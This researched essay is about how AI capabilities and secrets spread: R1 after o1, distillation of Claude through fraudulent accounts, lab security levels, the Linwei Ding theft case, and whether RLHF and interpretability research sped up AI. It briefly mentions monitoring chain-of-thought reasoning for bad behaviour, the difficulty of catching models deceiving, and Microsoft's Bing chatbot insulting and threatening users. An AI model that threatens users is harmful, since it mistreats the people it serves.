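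OpenAI published a few of o1's chains of thought but hid the rest, showing users only a summary. It wanted to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of bad behavior, and also mentioned competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training their own models on o1's reasoning.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining its method. About ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek published R1, which scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest that OpenAI had also used to test o1. Anyone could download R1's weights and read how DeepSeek had trained it.

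Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They took a language model that DeepSeek had already trained, gave it problems with answers that a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the others in the group:

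*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then *A*ᵢ is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. During training, R1-Zero's score on the contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It also began to write longer answers and check its own work, although nobody had given it examples of this.

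DeepSeek's researchers could infer from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that it kept working with more computation. They had to find out for themselves which rewards to use, and that they could skip the usual first step of training on worked examples. They had already published their method of comparing answers within a group in early 2024, before the announcement. DeepSeek has not said when it started work on R1, so outsiders can't tell how much time the announcement saved. How quickly DeepSeek released a preview suggests that its researchers were already close when o1 was announced.

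OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek also copied from its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to collect output from OpenAI's models, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). DeepSeek had not publicly responded when Liu (2026) reported on the dispute later that month in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

But DeepSeek's researchers had answered an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* reviewed their paper in 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that they denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying language model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not be certain that they had copied nothing else. But other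 laboratories' results with the published method suggested to him that it worked well enough without copying.

R1-Zero's results support Tunstall's view. The model nearly matched R1 at mathematics, although DeepSeek gave it no worked examples after training the initial language model. If the published account is accurate, DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning examples to reach that score, though it could still have used some to train R1.

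Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by opening its work to review. Other researchers soon applied the method to their own models. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but once a second group published one that worked, others no longer had to find their own, as in the earlier calculation about independent rediscovery.

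### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. It used an index that combines many tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. A year earlier, Epoch had found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The gap may have changed in 2026.

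A company with a three-month lead in performance may keep its secrets for more or less time than that. An open-weight developer might know all of the leader's methods and still be a year behind because it has fewer chips. Another might catch up quickly through its own research, without learning any of the leader's secrets. Companies also delay releasing finished models, so measuring the gap from release dates can make followers look closer than they are. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, was already a year old when the company announced it.

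The tests can also mislead. A developer can train a model to do well on popular tests, or to copy a stronger model's answers to common kinds of question, and the model may still be much weaker on unfamiliar work. The gap is therefore a rough guide to when the public can download a model with a given level of ability, but it is weak evidence of how the model acquired that ability.

### Papers and people

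Publication was the main source of knowledge in Cottier's cases, and it often helped indirectly. One group released a dataset, another a smaller model and a third software for training on many chips. Each release made it easier for the next group to build a model like GPT-3, though OpenAI had released none of these things. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade." In 2022 he thought it 70 percent likely that the leading developers would publish less, and OpenAI's handling of o1 fits that forecast. Companies now have rules about what their staff may publish, but one company's rules do not stop another from releasing the same result.

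Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI with several of his co-authors on the GPT-3 paper and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023. The founders knew from experience how to train a very large model, but they also had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for chips and staff.

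In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. DeepSeek had already published its method by then, so it is hard to say how much Meta gained from the new employees' knowledge and how much from their skill. People move between Chinese companies too. Guo and colleagues mark five contributors to their paper as having already left DeepSeek. One of them, Fuli Luo, later worked on Xiaomi's models.

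California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In Britain, DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. A licensed laboratory could offer similar terms for longer. During that time, the techniques its former staff remembered would lose value as outsiders made progress, though their general skill in training models would probably stay valuable for much longer.

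### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company learn from a competitor's product without hiring anyone. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's stronger model does not reveal how the competitor produced that model's ability.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It alleged that the companies used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

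Anthropic alleged that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. If this works, hiding a model's original chain of thought gives only partial protection. Other alleged requests asked Claude to grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also alleged that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

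In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's most powerful model to build its own Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports on researchers who thought the evidence was missing, and some who pointed to technical innovations in K3 itself.

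In September Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the replies as Kimi's, and then trained on them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives Anthropic's figures as nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period and more than 23 million exchanges of all kinds between May and July. Anthropic also alleged that another company, SenseTime, had bought records of Claude's answers from data vendors. Closing accounts would not stop a company that buys such records, because it never has to contact the original developer's service.

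Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that such accusations had "no factual or legal basis," according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Elon Musk and other critics called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained Claude on other people's work, according to Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’*. Their criticism doesn't address whether the copying happened.

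Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It can count the requests to its own service, but it must infer who sent them, and it has not published the records that would let others check. How much the answers improved anyone's model is even harder to know. Guo and colleagues trained the program that scored R1's helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, so even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek could have been useful.

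Anthropic says early evidence shows its newer defenses reducing the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has verified this with public evidence. If the claim is true, Anthropic's defenses moved some of the copying to a competitor.

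### What changes if the laboratory sells no access

A licensed laboratory that let no outsider use its models would prevent nearly all distillation of them. Resellers would have no access to sell, and data vendors would get no customer conversations. But if the laboratory offered a service to member governments, anyone with access could collect its answers for distillation. Outsiders could also keep distilling models that companies released before the prohibition.

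The laboratory would also have to be careful about announcements. Competitors learned from OpenAI's charts for o1 that a particular kind of training was worth pursuing, and Cottier thinks that publicity about GPT-3 did more to speed up the development of similar models than free computing power or public software. Even if the laboratory kept its models off the market, knowledge could still spread through published alignment results and departing staff, and outside researchers could make the same discoveries independently. Theft would also remain a risk, depending on how well the laboratory protects its computers and watches its insiders.

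### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The value of a leaked technique depends on how fast outsiders are improving without it. That rate is hard to measure because new models usually combine better methods with more computation. Anson Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting equations to more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. The equations related each model's accuracy in predicting text to its size, training data and year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

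In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Cottier estimates that correcting this imbalance reduced the computation needed for a given performance to about a third. If DeepMind had kept the finding secret and it had leaked, a recipient would have saved about 13 months, based on the earlier formula for time saved, *h* × log₂ *g*, with *h* at eight months and *g* at three.

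Other estimates of *h* lead to very different results. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty discussed earlier, argued in a December 2025 blog post that the computation needed to catch up with an existing ability might fall by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate it halves every two months, and the same leak saves only about three months. Scher called this a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. He was also measuring something different from Ho, because companies that are catching up can distill the leader's models and use better data.

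All these estimates come from a period of heavy investment and fairly open research. A general prohibition would probably slow outsiders down, which would make each leak more valuable to them. If the halving time rose from eight months to three years, a leaked technique worth a factor of three would save outsiders nearly five years.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions had produced the progress that Ho measured. They estimated that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without some of the best-known improvements, which together raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Improvements they assessed from other papers added less than another factor of ten. The total gain for small models was therefore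 less than a factor of 100, which means the computation needed halved no faster than about every 20 months.

Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Suppose the LSTM's error, excluding the part that no model can remove, falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) and the transformer's in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is the computation used and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a transformer trained with computation *C*, an LSTM then needs more computation by a factor proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If *b*/*a* were 1.25, an invented figure, this factor would grow tenfold whenever *C* grew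 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency by extrapolating to the largest models of 2023. If future insights, like the transformer, help most at large scale, a small group with few chips would gain little from stealing one. Limits on computing power would then protect some of a licensed laboratory's secrets even after they leaked.

The result depends on extrapolation, however, and it covers language models trained before reasoning models existed. The techniques behind reasoning models may be more useful to small groups. DeepSeek reported that R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying language model. Guo and colleagues also improved the reasoning of much smaller models by training them on R1's output. A small outside group could avoid most of the expense by starting from an open-weight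 model downloaded before a prohibition.

Techniques that help only at large scale are harder to rediscover, because small experiments give little sign that they are worth pursuing. A state with a hidden data center might have enough chips to use such a technique but too few to find it by trial and error. Learning which technique worked for the licensed laboratory could save the state years.

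## What could be stolen from a licensed AI laboratory, and what would protect it?

A thief could take an AI laboratory's model weights or its algorithmic insights. The weights would give the thief a working model at once. An algorithmic insight is useless until someone trains a model with it, which takes computing power, data and engineers. But the insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, while a stolen model falls behind newer ones.

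*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this method before its developers published it would still have had to train their own language models, but could have made them much more useful. A thief with no chips or engineers could still have sold the method to someone who had them.

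Under a general prohibition, stolen weights would probably be most useful to a group that could get chips but couldn't train its own model. A state with a hidden data center and its own researchers could do more with a research insight than with weights. The weights may also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a capable state could gain both by stealing the weights.

### What a slow connection can stop

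A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Suppose the laboratory limits all its outgoing data to one megabit (a million bits) per second. Copying the model out then takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

A connection a thousand times as fast would carry the same file in a little over two hours, so the speed limit gives the laboratory about three months to notice the transfer. The laboratory would be wise to plan for less time, because a thief might compress the file or settle for a less exact copy. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the laboratory would still need guards and locked hardware.

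A 1,000-character description of an insight is 8,000 bits and would pass through the same connection in less than a hundredth of a second. Even a complex training system with 50,000 lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would take 16 seconds. A limit low enough to stop these transfers would also stop ordinary email. Some insights fit in a sentence, so a researcher could remember one and repeat it in conversation.

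A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers and monitor every route out. In RAND's earlier report on weights, published in 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping weights off laptops even at the second-lowest of five security levels. Insights are much harder to confine because researchers need them in their code, documents and conversations.

### Forty-four ways to obtain an insight

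Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted Nevo's framework to insights with the help of 20 experts. Ten of them attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed in writing.

An insight is harder to protect if it is simple, many employees need it for their work, it exists in many places, or outsiders can infer it from a model's behavior. Thieves will want it more if it works in many kinds of model and will stay valuable for a long time. The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. For example, the basic idea of the transformer is simple enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call.

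The framework lists 44 ways of obtaining an insight, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Thirty-eight of them come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include watching screens, drawing employees into revealing conversations, and learning from people who have left.

The workshop participants consistently ranked human sources as the most serious category. This category covers bribery, extortion, seduction and job applicants working for someone else, as well as employees who say too much at a conference or a party. Experts also thought amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

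A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant that can read all of a laboratory's code may show a researcher secrets from a project they have no permission to see.

### Five levels of security

Each of the five security levels should stop most attacks by an opponent with a given amount of money, time and skill.

| Level | Opponent | Assumed resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
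| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behavior |
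| 4 | Leading intelligence service | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Shielded rooms, searches at the exit, limits on travel |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most AI developers could reach the first two levels without much disruption, and that level 3 resembles what defense contractors already do. The top two levels would change researchers' daily lives considerably. At level 4, they would work in rooms shielded against radio signals, without wireless internet or devices from outside. The laboratory would review their publications, set rules for their social media posts, restrict their foreign travel and require them to report certain relationships. They could work remotely only from approved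 locations.

Opening the most sensitive material would require two people. Staff would also have to take vacations, because a colleague covering their work may notice signs of wrongdoing. The laboratory might plant false information to trace leaks.

At level 5, researchers would need government clearance or an equivalent check, and they could discuss and work on protected insights only at approved sites. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, which would be especially difficult in AI research because it often combines ideas from several areas. The rules would apply even when someone urgently needed to fix a broken system. Even with these rules, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

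The levels are based on expert judgment, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. Participants answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed. Only one of the 20 participants is listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging attacks than at judging how much the defenses would slow research.

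The experts largely agreed about the lower levels, but some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the cost. Most of those from intelligence backgrounds thought such rooms were essential for protection against states. The framework includes no estimate of the harm a theft would cause. A laboratory could use it to work out what level 4 would involve, but would have to decide for itself which insights justify that much protection.

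### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented recent theft from an AI developer was committed by an employee whose job gave him access to the secrets. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's specialized chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text would pass through the one-megabit connection in 48 seconds.

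Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and a system that monitored some data transfers. It also limited access to these secrets to employees whose work required them, but Ding was one of those employees. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that in early December 2023 Google detected uploads Ding had made from China, but had not yet noticed his earlier ones. It also alleges that he told an investigator he only wanted a record of his work, signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and did not mention the earlier uploads.

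Ding resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

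In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. But in August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

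The theft convictions stood, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought was too low for such a serious theft. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

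Other engineers have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for stealing secrets from Google's self-driving car program, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump later pardoned him. The department also reported a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed sensors for detecting missiles. These cases differ too much to show how courts generally value AI secrets.

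Ding's case is good evidence that an insider can get past ordinary corporate security. It is weaker evidence about the theft of algorithmic insights, because the secrets he was charged with stealing mainly concerned hardware and the software that manages it. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that anyone had used the files, so the convictions do not show how much time, if any, the theft saved a Chinese company.

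### Was the warning about theft right?

In June 2024, after Ding's arrest had become public, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought insights needed strong protection years before weights did, because companies were already developing the insights, while the most dangerous models did not yet exist. He estimated that keeping their secrets could give American laboratories an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

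Aschenbrenner described companies where thousands of people had access to important secrets, with almost no background checks. But he thought these secrets could be protected, since perhaps only dozens of people at a company needed the details of any given breakthrough. He noted that some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. He thought that protecting secrets from foreign intelligence services would require the government's help, and that researchers would have to work in secure facilities under constant monitoring.

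The 24 months ended in June 2026 without public proof that China had stolen such a breakthrough during that time. Ding had copied his files before the period began. Aschenbrenner had expected reinforcement learning to be part of the next advance, and DeepSeek's R1, which relied on it, appeared seven months after his warning. But DeepSeek seems to have developed its method largely through its own research, though it may also have gained from distillation. So Aschenbrenner seems to have been right that a Chinese company would soon have an important technique, but probably wrong that it would be stolen.

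That judgment could change, because a successful theft may stay hidden for years. Google took 19 months to find Ding's uploads, even though they were in its own records, and American officials in 1944 did not know that Fuchs was spying. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that no theft took place.

Another objection to strict security is that most insights lose their value too soon to justify it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the weaker point that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years.

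Whether security is worthwhile depends on how much it slows research. Aschenbrenner discusses a slowdown of 10 percent, which would set a laboratory back 1.2 months each year. By the earlier estimates, a leaked technique that cuts the required computation to a third could save a rival 3 to 13 months. If the aim is to keep a lead, security makes up for the slowdown by preventing one such leak every 11 years if each would save the rival 13 months, or one every two and a half years if each would save 3 months. If each leak saved the rival only a month, security would have to prevent more than one a year. Nobody has measured the slowdown at levels 4 and 5, and it could be much greater than 10 percent.

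Arnold (2025), who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, still supports strict security for some AI. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* proposes leaving low-risk models largely unregulated but treating the most dangerous ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He notes that secure data centers take years to build, while AI models improve within months. This delay also supports the objection about short-lived secrets. A site started now would mainly protect later discoveries, because outsiders will have found many of today's insights before it is ready.

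The objection is weaker for a licensed laboratory, because the benefits of strict security would have more time to outweigh its drawbacks if a general prohibition slowed outsiders down.

### What a licensed laboratory could do that a company cannot

A licensed laboratory without customers could accept much tighter limits on outgoing data. A link of one megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of text each second, which is plenty for a small research staff but far too little for a service with millions of users. The laboratory could also cut its most sensitive computers off from outside networks, whereas a company that sells access to its best models has to keep at least some copies of the weights on computers that its customers can reach over a network.

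The licensing authority could also refuse to let research begin until the secure site was finished and its staff had passed vetting. An existing company that wanted level 5, by contrast, would have to suspend its most sensitive work for years or continue it without full protection in the meantime. The government could provide the vetting and counterintelligence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the top levels may require. A licensing law could make it a crime to remove protected research, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the thief meant to help a foreign government, which they failed to prove in Ding's case.

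A company researcher who objects to exit searches and travel limits can join a competitor. Under a general prohibition, that researcher could lawfully continue the same work only at another licensed laboratory, which would probably have similar rules. Some good researchers would leave the field instead, and compartmentalization would still make it harder for the rest to help one another.

A prohibition would also make each licensed laboratory a more attractive target. Intelligence services now divide their attention among several leading companies and can learn much from published work and public products. If only a few sites could lawfully do the most advanced research, every interested state would know where to look. A licensed laboratory should therefore plan for the billion-dollar operation at level 5, even if an AI company today might reasonably aim lower.

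### The risk from auditors and inspectors

The countries that gave up this research would want proof that the laboratory was obeying its license. But every auditor or inspector who sees an insight is another person who could reveal it. If *n* people know a secret and each independently has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 researchers and an invented risk of 0.1 percent each, that is about 10 percent a year. If 50 foreign inspectors also learn the secret, and each has a risk of 0.5 percent because their own governments may ask them for information, the chance rises to about 30 percent.

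The laboratory could reduce this risk by showing inspectors only what they need. An inspector checking a limit on computing power can count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code. One checking whether the weights are secure needs to see the locks, networks and access records, but not the training method.

Checking a safety claim is harder. To judge whether the laboratory has interpreted a test result correctly, an auditor may need to know how the model was trained, and that may include the insight the laboratory is protecting. Staff could run the auditor's tests on site and release only the results. But the auditor would still remember any methods they had seen, and a sentence in the final report could reveal one.

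Foreign inspectors are harder to vet than staff. Groves had to accept Fuchs largely on Britain's word, and a licensed laboratory might have to rely on other governments to vet their inspectors. If the host country rejected too many inspectors, other countries might suspect it was hiding something. Inspectors would eventually go home, where the host country might be unable to prosecute them for what they revealed.

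Auditors can also make theft less likely, especially if they check security without seeing the research. Google's records contained evidence of Ding's uploads from the beginning, and an independent review of those records might have exposed him more than a year earlier.

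## Would alignment results help outsiders build general agents?

A licensed laboratory would have good reasons to publish its alignment research. Outside experts could find mistakes in it, and developers of AI systems still allowed under the prohibition could use it to make those systems safer.

Safety methods often fail when outsiders examine them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied nine new defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The inventors had tested their own defenses, and a leading conference had accepted the papers. Athalye and his colleagues defeated six completely and a seventh partly. A laboratory that kept its safety methods secret might go on trusting one that an outsider could have broken.

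But some alignment results, like the method with the smaller black box, are also algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define the term to include techniques that improve "other desirable features" of AI systems, and much of alignment research fits that description.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a way to teach an AI system a goal that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game, asked which clip was better, and trained an AI system on the answers. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

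In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, applied the method to GPT-3. They objected that GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet rather than do what a user asks. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

First, the contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

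1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

An answer with a one-point lead therefore has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the version trained by imitation.

The contractors preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred the new one about 85 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning for the large model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

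The method mainly helped people use abilities that the model already had, so that factor of 100 doesn't belong in the earlier formula for time saved, where it would give more than four years. The contractors judged which answers they liked, on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent. A small model that follows instructions still stores much less knowledge than a large one. The training even lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

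This would still help someone building a forbidden agent, who also wants a system that does as it is told. The trained models usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for toxic text, their models' output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

### Did it speed up AI?

OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By one estimate the service had 100 million monthly users two months later. People who worried about the pace of AI then asked whether the alignment researchers had made things worse.

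In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some of which he had led at OpenAI. He had never thought RLHF would be enough, because people can't reliably judge the actions of a system that knows more than they do. But he thought researchers needed a working version before they could study that problem. He also argued that companies would have developed the method anyway once it became profitable, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought that keeping models awkward to use would have hidden their capabilities, so progress might have come more suddenly later. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

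Oliver Habryka, who runs the website where Christiano posted this, disagreed. He thought feedback training accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the acceleration at 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the whole release of ChatGPT, and gave more of the credit for its success to its free, simple chat page.

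They had little evidence that could settle the matter. In 2022 OpenAI offered two versions of its model. The earlier one had learned by imitating highly rated answers, and the later one had also gone through reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, but commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two might differ in other ways, such as their training data. Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users in February 2023. He thought Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning and that the result was unfit to sell. He was guessing about Microsoft's training, and others blamed poor data.

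Another critic argued that if companies would have invented feedback training anyway, the alignment researchers had achieved nothing by inventing it first. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. That is fair, but inventing a method sooner also lets people who want more capable AI use it sooner.

Christiano's best argument was that others would soon have found the method, and this seems right for 2022, when several rich companies were competing to sell language models. The argument would be much weaker under a general prohibition, because far fewer groups would be looking for the next such method.

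### From induction heads to H3

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model. Amodei, whose company does a great deal of this research, argues that nobody has solid evidence of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power in the real world, partly because researchers can't yet "catch the models red-handed" thinking about doing so. If he is right, a licensed laboratory would need good interpretability tools to know whether its systems were safe.

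In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described the induction head, a small mechanism within a transformer's attention, which lets the model use earlier words. When a word reappears, the induction head finds the earlier place and predicts that the same word will follow it again. If "Klaus Fuchs" appeared in the first paragraph and the model now reads "Klaus," the induction head makes "Fuchs" more likely. Olsson and colleagues thought such mechanisms might explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its instructions.

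Other researchers were trying to replace attention because the computation it needs grows with the square of a text's length. A text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much computation. State-space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it, can do the same job with computation that grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the length. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 then takes about 13 times as much computation, but these models were worse at language.

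Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues looked for the reason in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They found that the existing models were bad at recalling a particular earlier word and at comparing words in different places, both of which an induction head does. One of their tests was associative recall, in which the model reads a list of pairs, such as "a 2, b 4, c 3," and must answer "4" when it next sees "b." Fu and colleagues sketched how a small attention model could solve this, using an idea from Anthropic's account of induction heads.

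Fu and colleagues then designed a state-space model, H3, that could do the task too. One layer stores the most recent words and another carries information across the whole text. The model multiplies their outputs, which lets it connect a word with whatever followed that word earlier in the text. In an appendix, they constructed a tiny H3 with four parallel parts, one for each possible key, and proved that it solves the task. When a key appears again, only the part for that key produces an answer.

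According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, H3 was the first to close most of the gap with attention. Its main remaining weakness was that it treated every word the same way. Dao and Albert Gu fixed this in a design called Mamba in December 2023. Companies including AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

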